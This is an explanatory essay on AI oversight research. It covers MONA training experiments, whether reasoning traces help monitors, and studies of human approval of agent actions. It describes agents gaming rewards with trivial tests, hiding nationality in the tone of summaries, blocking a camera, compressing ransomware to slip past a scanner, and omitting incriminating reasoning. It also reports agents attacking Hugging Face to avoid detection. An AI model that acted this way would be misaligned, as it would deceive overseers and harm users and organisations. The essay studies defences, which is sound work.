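Farquhar and colleagues formalize this point in Theorem 3.1, using control incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. The researchers find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An incentive exists wherever a path of arrows leads from the agent's current action, through the thing, to something that counts towards the score. In ordinary reinforcement learning every later reward counts, so the paths run through every later situation, including the state of any test,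 sensor or log that affects a later reward. Under MONA only the immediate reward and the approval count, so the agent has an incentive to control those two and the current situation, but nothing later. It might know how to sabotage next week's evaluation, but training gives today's step no credit for doing so.

The theorem covers what training rewards, not what the agent will do. An agent can still take the first step of a hack because that step looks good on its own, and Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that this never happens. In their example, an agent chooses between an upper path that gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and a lower path that gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the lower path and ends with −91. Looking further ahead doesn't reliably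 produce higher rewards, so one can't simply argue that an agent with a short horizon won't carry out long hacks. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Daniel Filan in an interview (2025) that the team found no assumptions it was happy with that would give a strong guarantee.

### Three experiments with identical step rewards

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments designed to invite multi-step hacks. Both methods received the same reward for each step and differed only in whether rewards from later steps were also credited to earlier ones. The approval came from language models in two of the environments and from a computed score in the third, rather than from people.

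In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then the program. A second model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. This imitates cases where developers depend on the agent for part of its own evaluation. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn.

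After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its solution returned any list unchanged. The length penalty probably made this worse, since the fake solution is shorter than a real one. The agent's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests it had not written. The MONA agent, whose program for the same problem did sort the list, earned a lower measured reward but did better on those separate tests.

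A trivial test can still be correct, so it isn't obvious why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too. Lindner told Filan he thought the rating model, although told to judge correctness, probably also scored fuller tests slightly higher. He said the team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. So MONA removed the pressure towards bad tests, and the agent seems to have written fuller ones because of the rater's scoring and its own existing tendencies. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had the same rater, but the later reward outweighed the higher scores for fuller tests.

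The second environment concerned loan decisions that should ignore nationality. The same model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone. A monitoring model read the summary and penalised any reference to nationality, even an indirect one. The researchers had rigged the data so that the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow in 70% of cases and nationality in all of them, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

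The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The agent with ordinary reinforcement learning scored well above that, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the agent called her debt-to-income ratio very low. When only "Welsh" was changed to "English", it warned of an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration. Across the data, switching only the nationality sharply reduced this agent's score and made no difference to the MONA agent's.

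In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still left it out and hid it in the tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. The monitor therefore may not have caused the hiding, which complicates the usual account of how training makes reasoning traces less truthful.

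The third environment was a four-by-four grid with an agent, a hole and two boxes. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in, but the reward was 1 for every box, so an agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both. For the approval, the researchers trained a separate agent to put only one box in the hole, and calculated how much reward that agent could expect from each position. Since it would never exploit a blocked camera, blocking the camera earned no approval.

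In this environment, the researchers also varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent started to block the camera, first from starting positions where this took few moves and eventually from all of them. Random errors in the approval made agents trained with short horizons less competent, but some middle range of horizons still produced competent agents that didn't cheat. In another test, the researchers used MONA to train an agent that always blocked the camera, and it stopped doing so. This shows that the method changes which behavior is rewarded and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the trick.

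The experiments suggest that having people score each step isn't enough if the agent is then trained with the usual algorithm. The agents that hacked also had step scores, but their training added later rewards to those scores, so they learned steps that looked acceptable and also set up a high reward later. Lindner told Filan that some people originally used "process supervision" to mean what MONA does, but that the term now usually means rewarding individual steps and still optimising for the sum of those rewards.

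In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in mathematics. They trained a step scorer on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected at OpenAI, then used it to train language models. When the algorithm credited each step with the sum of all later scores, the models learned to produce high-scoring remarks about how to approach a problem without solving it, and training collapsed almost immediately. Crediting each step with the lowest score from that point on greatly reduced the problem. Both methods look ahead, unlike MONA, but the collapse shows that human step labels don't prevent reward hacking by themselves.

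### Approval computed from outcomes

An overseer's forecast can be wrong, and an alternative is to base approval on what actually happens. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loans. They had a frozen copy of the model, one that no longer learned, make a decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as the approval for that summary. Although the optimisation was still short-sighted, the agent learned to put nationality into the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model rejected loans with gloomy summaries.

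The researchers therefore want approval to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer and never on its real consequences. They rank the possible sources of approval by how far they depend on outcomes, with the safest first:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What could still earn it |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Only steps that would help the overseer, which limits the agent most |
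| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | Steps the overseer can see the point of, including ones they would not have thought of |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | A hack that the forecaster foresees and the overseer doesn't |
| Finishes the task themselves in a simulator | A hack that the agent nudges the overseer into completing unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
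| Lets the agent finish the task for real | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. In the loan task, a prediction market could lead the overseer to reward the hack without ever learning of it, even though a market seems clearly better than one person's opinion. The traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the summary.

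The same problem affects a popular labelling method that is cheaper than paying people. Developers have a model complete the task many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right final answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two errors this causes in mathematics. A wrong step gets a good label when the model later corrects itself, and a sound step gets a bad label when the model later makes a mistake. *SCAN* (2025) points out that a scorer trained on such labels only estimates how likely the completing model is to reach the right answer from a given step. The frozen loan model supplied nearly the same estimate.

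In mathematics, the damage is mostly noise. For an agent it could be much worse, because using the borrowed password would get a high label whenever it tended to get the job done. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude labels of this kind from MONA. However, the label's effect depends on which model completes the task. The approval in the camera experiment was also an expected reward, but it was harmless because the agent it was based on would never have finished the hack. Similarly, if the completing model refused to use other people's passwords, finding one would not get a higher label, but developers would already need a well-behaved model to produce the labels.

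### A monitor as a training signal

Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that developers are training to make money with a computer. It discovers that it can open email accounts, send messages that install ransomware and collect the payments. Nobody anticipated this, but the developers' basic scanner for outgoing code catches the agent.

Suppose the developers now use the scanner's verdict as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning. The scheme gets a reward of 100 when it goes undetected and −200 when the scanner catches it, which happens nine times in ten. The average reward is −170, so the agent should learn to abandon the scheme. But if the agent sometimes compresses the malicious code, and the scanner then catches only one attempt in ten, the average reward for those attempts is 70, and training will reinforce the compression. The agent will have learned to get ransomware past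 the scanner instead of learning not to send it, and the scanner's results will falsely reassure the developers.

Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a weak dose selects for the bacteria that survive it. Under MONA, the agent gains nothing by compressing the code, because an overseer with no particular view on compression has no reason to rate a compressed attachment above a plain one. The overseer would also have to approve the scheme's earlier steps, and most overseers would probably hesitate to approve hundreds of messages to strangers with code attached.

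The example works only if the steps are small. If one step covered writing the messages, sending them and receiving the money, the payment would be immediate reward, and MONA would reinforce the crime as any other method would. The example is also a reason not to train on the monitor's verdict, but it is not a reason to go without a monitor. Farquhar and colleagues advised more monitoring for the systems of early 2025 and thought MONA was probably unnecessary, because those systems could do only limited harm. Agents have since attacked real organisations during the AISI tests of July 2026, so the advice may be worth reconsidering.

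### Harm done in one step

MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming experiment, an agent could use its second step to write a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty, rather than MONA, limited this.

Farquhar and colleagues reply with what they call a pragmatic argument, that people can catch single-step hacks more easily because one step gives the agent less room to mislead them or draw them into situations they don't understand. This argument depends heavily on the size of the step. Lindner advised choosing the largest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For example, developers might let an agent work for an hour instead of a day and then judge whether its approach is good. The harm an agent can do in an hour has presumably changed since then.

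Experience with chatbots is a reason for caution. Developers commonly train them on people's ratings of single responses, which Lindner regards as basically MONA, and this has produced chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. Flattery is a fairly mild failure, which fits the claim that the remaining hacks are the less dangerous ones. But it also shows that people can keep approving of something bad, one step at a time, for a long time.

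### Good methods that nobody understands

A method that withholds reward from steps people don't understand will also withhold it from some good steps. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the DeepMind program played a move, the 37th, that top players first thought was a mistake and later came to regard as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance.

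Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example weaker than it looks. When Lee Sedol came back to the board, he thought about the move for a long time rather than dismissing it, and commentators found it unusual but did not call it absurd. Some openings that Go programs discovered did look wrong to experts, but they often made sense after about ten moves. An overseer with time to explore the consequences, or a team of experts who debated the move, might have approved it.

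A mathematical result also supports MONA. If the approval for a step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, an agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the expert, because at every point in the task it picks the next step the expert would judge best. An agent that imitated the expert could at best match them. Lindner expects the advantage to be large in practice because judging an idea is easier than coming up with one. He often sees research proposals that he thinks are excellent but would never have come up with himself.

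How much performance MONA gives up therefore has to be measured. Filan suggested training a Go program with the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Because Go has a perfect scoring rule, the restriction could only make such a program worse, so the experiment would test how much performance is lost but couldn't show any benefit. Most office work is scored much less accurately than Go, and the restriction can then improve results. Of the two programming agents, the one that optimised the full reward wrote the worse programs.

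### Persuading the approver

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control some things, including the approval. It can raise its approval by doing something useful or by making a poor step look useful. Letting the agent explain its step helps an honest agent get credit for a good idea, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that it also makes this kind of hack more likely. MONA removes the reward for setting up a hack over earlier steps, such as spending twenty steps winning an overseer's trust to exploit it on the twenty-first.

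The researcher Richard Ngo raised a subtler objection in 2020, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer who forecasts the future has to imagine it, and can be fooled by what they imagine. They may correctly foresee that a step will lead to a result they would like, without seeing that they would reject the route to it. Filan observed that the problem arises when the overseer's foresight is partial. An overseer who sees only the good result approves the step, whereas one who foresees nothing gives it no credit and one who sees the whole route refuses it.

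Lindner thought this middle state was uncommon when a person does the forecasting, and had trouble thinking of realistic cases. Filan suggested one in which the agent sets up something else to do the work, such as a program or a company, and the overseer knows what it will achieve but not how. This case seems more realistic now. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra built an unattended helper with every available action enabled. A busy overseer might approve such a helper because it would obviously keep the code checks passing.

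### Byrnes's objections

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes criticised this approach before the MONA experiments appeared, when people called it process-based supervision. He accepts its central claim that training won't reinforce an agent for gaining money, influence or access that is useful later if it never passes rewards back through real-world consequences. But he doubts that this is enough, and he expects the resulting agents to be much less capable.

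His safety objection is that an agent may come to care about the distant future anyway. Overseers care about what a step will lead to, so predicting its consequences helps an agent predict whether they will approve it. A capable agent will therefore form expectations about the future, and it may also form preferences about it. Training will strengthen those preferences as long as they lead to steps that overseers like. In a situation the training never covered, the same preferences could lead to steps that overseers would reject, and a correction might then arrive too late. Farquhar and colleagues largely concede this. They write that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, but that an agent could still pursue a hack for reasons it acquired elsewhere. The camera experiment, in which MONA removed a habit of cheating, is only mildly reassuring, because that agent cheated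 openly during training, where the cheating could be corrected.

The objection about capability is that an overseer may know too little to recognize the most useful step. An agent that has spent three days tracing a fault in unfamiliar software might propose timing a particular database query. This may be the right thing to do, but an overseer who hasn't followed the work can confirm only that it is sensible, which is also true of a hundred other measurements. The approval has to pick out the one that would move the project forward, because the agent has no other reason to prefer it. Byrnes thinks the overseer would often have to redo much of the project to judge properly, and that the problem would be worst for steps taken to find something out, because their value is so hard to explain to an outsider.

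Farquhar and colleagues can answer that approval during training is allowed to be slow and expensive. They suggest that developers could commission whole research projects to judge a step, which would be out of the question while an agent is working. Lindner's experience with research proposals is also some evidence in their favor, although a proposal is a self-contained document written for people without the background, and a step in the middle of a long job isn't. The noise results from the camera experiment don't settle the matter, because those errors were random and an overseer without context makes systematic ones, repeatedly undervaluing the same kinds of steps. Lindner agreed with Filan that systematic errors could be a bigger problem. Both language-model tasks were only two steps long, so an overseer needed hardly any context to judge them. Of all the objections to MONA, this one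 seems to have the least evidence on either side.

### Later tests

In March 2026 Heath, an independent researcher, returned to the camera environment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), first checking the original comparison against the data Google DeepMind had released. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. Heath took these figures from the released results and did not retrain the agents, so they confirm the original analysis more than the finding itself.

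Heath then replaced the ideal approval with something closer to what developers would have in practice. He trained two simple classifiers on examples of behaviour, one to predict whether a step belonged to an intended solution and one to predict whether it belonged to a hack, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases and evidently failed in nearly all the others.

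An agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the absence of cheating is very weak evidence that the training prevented it. The best agent was also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings were run only once. More training might have produced a competent agent, whether honest or cheating. The experiment does show how much the original result depended on its approval signal, which came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly.

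There appears to be no published test of MONA on a current language model, or on any task with more than a handful of realistic steps. Farquhar and colleagues also tried an environment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, but ordinary reinforcement learning never settled on the collusion they had expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent. Lindner said in 2025 that the team had hoped for much more realistic demonstrations, but had started when training language models over many steps was still very hard. He expected it to be easier by then, and it is routine now. A convincing test would train a present-day coding agent with MONA and with ordinary reinforcement learning on jobs that take hours, with people giving some of the approvals, and compare the quality of the finished work as well as the amount of cheating.

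## What an agent's reasoning shows that its actions do not

Step approval is based on the assumption that a reviewer can learn something from an agent's reasoning that the action doesn't show. The clearest example is a permitted action that an agent could take for either a good reason or a bad one.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old results. In one session, the user asked it to. In another, the agent wrongly believes it created the folder, which belongs to a colleague. The command is identical, and the agent's permissions allow it both times. Anthropic lists such errors among the main reasons agents do damage, for example when an agent mistakes someone else's branch for its own or a shared system for a test copy.

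Suppose an online shop has a test that expects an order of exactly $50 to ship free. The program charges $5 for shipping, so the test fails, and the agent changes the test to expect the charge. The edit looks the same whatever the agent's reason for making it. If the agent read the shop's policy and found that free shipping starts above $50, it corrected a mistake, but if it changed the test only to make it pass, it may have hidden a bug.

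A reviewer who sees only the edit has to treat all such edits alike. If 20 in 100 are attempts to disable a test, allowing them all misses 20 bad edits, and stopping them all interrupts 80 legitimate ones. In general, if a share p of the occurrences of an action are unacceptable, a reviewer who sees only the action will misjudge at least the smaller of p and 1 − p. However good their judgement, the reviewer needs more information to do better than that.

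Reviewers usually see more than a single action. The user's request to delete the folder is in the conversation, and the agent's earlier tool calls show whether it opened the shipping policy. The reasoning therefore adds only what those records don't show, such as why the agent thought the folder was its own.

An agent can also do the right thing for a bad reason. It might change the shipping test only to make it pass, and the new test might happen to match the policy. A reviewer can decide whether to keep the edit mostly by checking it against the policy. The agent's reason matters much more for deciding whether to reward the step in training or to give the agent forty more failing tests to fix.

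### Purposes, premises and rejected alternatives

A reasoning trace can show the agent's purpose, the facts it relies on, and the options it rejected. Rules and confirmation prompts can capture some of this too.

| What the trace can reveal | Example | What a rule could do | What a confirmation prompt could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The agent edits the test so that it will pass | State which purposes are acceptable, though someone still has to work out the actual one | Help if the prompt includes the agent's reason |
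| Factual premise | The agent believes it created the folder | Require the agent to check ownership first | Help if the user recognises the folder as a colleague's |
| Rejected alternative | The agent thought of asking for access but decided it would take too long | Require the agent to try asking first | Very little, because the prompt shows only the chosen action |

False premises are the easiest of these to deal with without reading the agent's reasoning. Computers record who created a file, so a permission could limit the agent to deleting files it made during the session. But whoever writes the permission has to foresee which belief will matter, and an agent relies on dozens of beliefs in an ordinary task, such as that this database is the test copy, that last night's backup worked, or that nobody else is using the machine. A trace may show which belief an action depends on, so the reviewer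 can check that one. The reviewer can also correct a false premise with a short reply, such as "That's Maria's folder."

An agent's purpose is harder to cover with rules written in advance than its actions are. "Edit a test only if the test is wrong" is a clear rule, but whoever applies it has to infer why the agent edited the test. A confirmation prompt could state the agent's reason in a sentence. A user who allows the edit because of that sentence has approved a very short reasoning step, so the difference between a confirmation and step approval depends partly on how much of the reason the prompt shows.

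Some purposes become visible only over many steps. GPT-6 Astra made contributions to build trust in AISI's simulation, and only a statement of their purpose could have revealed the plan early.

Of everything in an agent's reasoning, the alternatives it rejected leave the least evidence elsewhere. Suppose an agent considers asking a colleague for access, decides that would take all afternoon, and chooses to log in with a borrowed password instead. The record of its actions won't include the option it rejected. A reviewer who sees only the login can refuse it, but the agent will then look for another way in. If the reviewer has also read about the rejected option, they can tell the agent to go back and ask the colleague.

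The options an agent weighed may also show that it knew about a limit and decided to ignore it, in which case another rule may not help much. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, partly because they worried that an automatic scorer would notice they had obtained their answers improperly. The main problem therefore does not seem to have been a missing rule.

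Reading about rejected options can also mislead a reviewer. If an agent considers using the colleague's password and then decides against it, a reviewer who stops reading before the decision would be needlessly alarmed.

Blocking an action without considering the agent's reasons is sensible when the action is dangerous whatever the reason, such as sending passwords to an unknown website. Anthropic distinguishes four explanations for a dangerous action: the agent went too far in trying to help, it made an honest mistake, someone planted hostile instructions in something it read, or it was pursuing a goal of its own. (In March 2026 Anthropic said it did not currently see the last of these in practice.) Its defence against all four is to block the action. This doesn't help with the shipping test, where the edit is harmful in one case and useful in the other.

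Even after an action is blocked, the agent's reason for trying it affects what should happen next. If the agent made an honest mistake, it needs a correction. If it followed planted instructions, someone should find the file they came from. If it had a goal of its own, the user should probably stop using that model.

### Evidence that reading the reasoning helps

Most of the evidence on whether seeing an agent's reasoning improves a reviewer's judgement comes from AI reviewers, usually called monitors. It is now typical for one advanced model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Researchers measure a monitor by its recall (the share of real misbehaviour it flags) and its false alarms.

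In work that predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compared monitors in 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that monitoring a model's reasoning was far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. This is strong evidence that reasoning traces contain useful information. But a person approving steps would normally see the actions anyway, so the result doesn't quite measure what they would gain from seeing the reasoning as well.

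*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, mentions tests presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. In those tests, reading the reasoning sometimes helped to identify problems that a monitor missed when it was given only the actions.

The likely explanation is that models sometimes write down what they are about to do wrong. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than one that leaves the intention out. A monitor that reads such a statement needs to do very little interpretation.

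The benefit then depends on how often the reasoning contains the statement, and this seems to be less common in newer models. OpenAI tests this by giving some monitors only the task's inputs and the reasoning. Their recall, which indicates how much the reasoning reveals, was lower for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models. The LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

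Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that when OpenAI told Astra someone was monitoring its reasoning, some successful simulated attacks consisted entirely of tool calls, with no reasoning to read. Reviewing traces after the fact reveals little in such cases. Step approval has an advantage here because the agent must write a step and get it approved before it can act. The step may still be untrue, particularly if the agent's training penalised incriminating reasoning.

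AISI has tracked such changes across several generations of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the future of monitoring agents through their reasoning, but he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

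### A check that never reads the agent's text

By contrast, Anthropic designed the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode to work without the agent's reasoning. The classifier's input also leaves out the agent's messages to the user, the short descriptions attached to its tool calls and the results those calls return.

Anthropic removes the agent's words because the agent might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It could write that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, or that "this target is definitely agent-owned". Both are factual premises that a reviewer would want to see and check. But the classifier can't look up who owns a branch, so it can only accept or reject the claim without checking it. Whether such a claim is useful or dangerous depends on whether the reviewer can verify it.

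The classifier's input leaves out tool results for a different reason, which is that hostile instructions usually enter through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent obeys. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still block the action because the agent is sending passwords to an outside address that the user never mentioned. The drawback is that if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never gave, the classifier can't check whether the agent found the number in a list or made it up.

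Anthropic also tried a version that included the agent's messages and the tool results, and it did worse on the test set of real oversteps. This is limited evidence against showing reasoning, because Anthropic published no figure for the drop and the set has only 52 cases, so each case is worth about two percentage points. The version also added both kinds of text at once, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the agent's messages. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision. These are separate mechanisms, since a reviewer could get lost in a long transcript even if nothing in it was persuasive.

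A third version saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages. It missed the fewest oversteps but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Persuasion may not fully explain the missed oversteps, because including the user's messages also led to more of them, even though the user isn't trying to persuade the classifier. Perhaps almost any text that could justify an action makes the classifier more willing to allow it, whoever wrote the text. The final design's mistakes about consent are consistent with this explanation.

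Anthropic regards checks on an agent's reasoning and checks on its actions as complementary. An agent's reasoning may reveal its intentions even when its actions look harmless, and an agent that hides its intentions may still break a rule about actions.

### A monitor that did worse with more to read

AISI later had GPT-6.2 Astra review records of violations that GPT-6 Astra had committed in a security simulation involving no real systems. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains the comparison, and Exame reported the figures.

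According to Exame, the system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor got worse. If there were only twenty or thirty records, much of the gap could be due to chance.

Out of every 100 violations, the monitor caught 81 from the actions alone and 49 with the reasoning added. Assuming that it reviewed the same records both times, it missed at least 32 violations with the reasoning that it had caught without it. It may have missed as many as 51, if the reasoning also helped it catch all 19 that it had missed before. The reasoning could therefore have helped in a fair number of cases and still have done more harm than good overall.

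The reported figures also leave out false alarms, and without them a higher miss rate doesn't prove worse judgement. Suppose, hypothetically, that the monitor reviewed 100 violations and 900 harmless records. From the actions alone, it misses 19 violations and wrongly flags 180 harmless records, for 199 errors. With the reasoning, it misses 51 and wrongly flags 45, for 96 errors. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the reasoning has improved the monitor. If a miss is ten times as bad, the weighted totals are 370 without the reasoning and 555 with it, so the monitor has become worse. Misses on attacks usually are much worse than false alarms, so the result is worrying in any case, but the false-alarm figures could change how it should be interpreted.

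Seeing an agent's reasoning as well as its actions could not make an ideal reviewer do worse on average, with misses and false alarms weighted by how bad they are, because the reviewer could always ignore the reasoning. If AISI's monitor did do worse by that measure, the problem was how it used the reasoning, and a different procedure might fix it.

One such procedure is to review each record twice, once without the reasoning and once with it, and to stop the agent if either review raises a flag. On the same records and with the same verdicts, this would have missed no more than 19%, and fewer if the reasoning exposed anything new. Reviewers would catch more bad methods this way, but the reasoning could no longer spare an honest agent an interruption, because it could only add to their suspicion. An edit to a failing test looks suspicious on its own, so the agent would be stopped despite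 its explanation about the $50 threshold.

### Whether reasoning informs or persuades

A reasoning trace may help a reviewer judge an action better, because it contains facts about the agent's purpose and beliefs that the action lacks. It may also mislead the reviewer, because it contains a case for the action that the reviewer may give too much weight. The same trace could do both. If an agent writes "I created this folder an hour ago, so I can delete it", the reviewer can see which belief to check, but may accept it as a reason to approve the deletion without checking it.

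The conflicting results may partly reflect different kinds of misconduct. An agent that sets out to cheat may say so in its reasoning, which gives a monitor decisive evidence. But when an agent oversteps while trying to help, Anthropic describes the behaviour as hard to catch because the agent has no hostile reasoning and its action looks like sensible problem-solving. Its reasoning will contain a sincere argument for going ahead, which can be very convincing.

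This explanation could fit the AISI result, though that is a guess. In the institute's earlier tests, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and a monitor that read this might have agreed that no harm would follow. But the test concerned violations in a security setting, where one might equally have expected the traces to contain evidence of wrongdoing.

A good way to separate the two accounts would be to show monitors the same harmful actions with different accompanying text. One group would see the actions alone, and a second would also see the agent's real reasoning. A third would see the actions with an equally long passage about unrelated work. If this group also missed more violations than the first, length would be at least part of the problem. A fourth would see the actions with a justification written by a model given only the command, so the text couldn't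 contain any information about the agent's beliefs or goals. If this justification raised the miss rate as much as the real reasoning did, persuasion would be the better explanation.

Researchers could also strip out the argument by reducing each trace to a list of facts, such as "believes it created the folder; did not check". If monitors did better with the list than with the actions alone, the trace must have contained useful information, whatever effect its wording had. But whoever writes the list has to read the original trace and might be persuaded by it too.

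Each version should also include harmless actions. Reasoning that informs monitors will make them more willing to clear harmless actions than harmful ones. If they clear both more often by about the same amount, they have only become more lenient.

The choice of monitor also matters. According to Exame, AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Its monitor and agent were closely related, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra might both miss the same flaw in an argument. Another company's model could have checked the traces, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

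The cases that make reasoning worth reading are probably also the hardest to monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. In the shipping example, the reasoning may be the only clue. If the agent writes a plausible sentence about the policy, the reviewer can compare it with the policy but not with anything in the edit.

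### What carries over to human reviewers

If a purpose or belief appears only in the trace, neither a model nor a person who sees only the action can take it into account, however experienced the person is. The miss rates may not apply to people, because they depend on how a particular model weighs what it reads, and a person might be harder or easier to persuade.

The user knows things that no monitor can find in the transcript. An agent's claim that the user implicitly approved a deletion may sway a classifier, but the user can remember whether they did. The user can also judge claims about who owns a folder or what a request meant. Many users know less than the monitor about technical matters, such as whether a database command can be reversed, and so have more reason to take the agent's word for them. People are also less likely than a closely related model to share the agent's blind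 spots, though they have their own.

The double review would be easy to try with people. An approval screen could show the command first, ask for a provisional answer, then reveal the reasoning and let the reviewer change that answer. The software would record each change. After a few hundred decisions, including some on harmful commands planted as tests, an organisation would know how often seeing the reasoning had helped its own reviewers catch a problem and how often it had led them to drop a valid objection.

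## How well people judge reasoning steps

Showing a person an agent's reasoning helps only if the person reads and judges it. Most experiments on human reviewers have tested whether people notice a dangerous command or a flaw in a plan, and only a few have tested how well they read a reasoning trace. The work on commands and plans is still relevant, because people reviewing reasoning will presumably get tired and distracted in the same ways.

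### Single commands

Anthropic tested this before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of those the testers refused.

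Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop may reflect fatigue or habit, but the late group may also contain more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts in real work, and if the testers refused harmless commands at about that rate, they were four or five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one. That would suggest they were paying some attention, though they still stopped few of the dangerous commands. Because those commands were clearly dangerous, most of the testers who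 approved one had probably not read it properly, so the study is better evidence about attention than about judgement.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested.

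These were real projects, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Comparing only flagged sessions could also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24. If the safety systems flagged those 24 and enough harmless sessions to total 381 in manual mode and 1,000 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if blocked commands tended to trigger flags. There is no sign that it did, but Anthropic would have to publish the rate of harm across all sessions to rule it out.

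People caught far more in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke an instruction from the user. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the requests that broke an instruction.

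The most likely reason for the difference is how often something was wrong, since people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. In Yan's experiment 39% of actions were bad, and in the other experiment half were, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad action in a whole session. Yan also described every action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money, and these descriptions are much easier to judge than a shell command.

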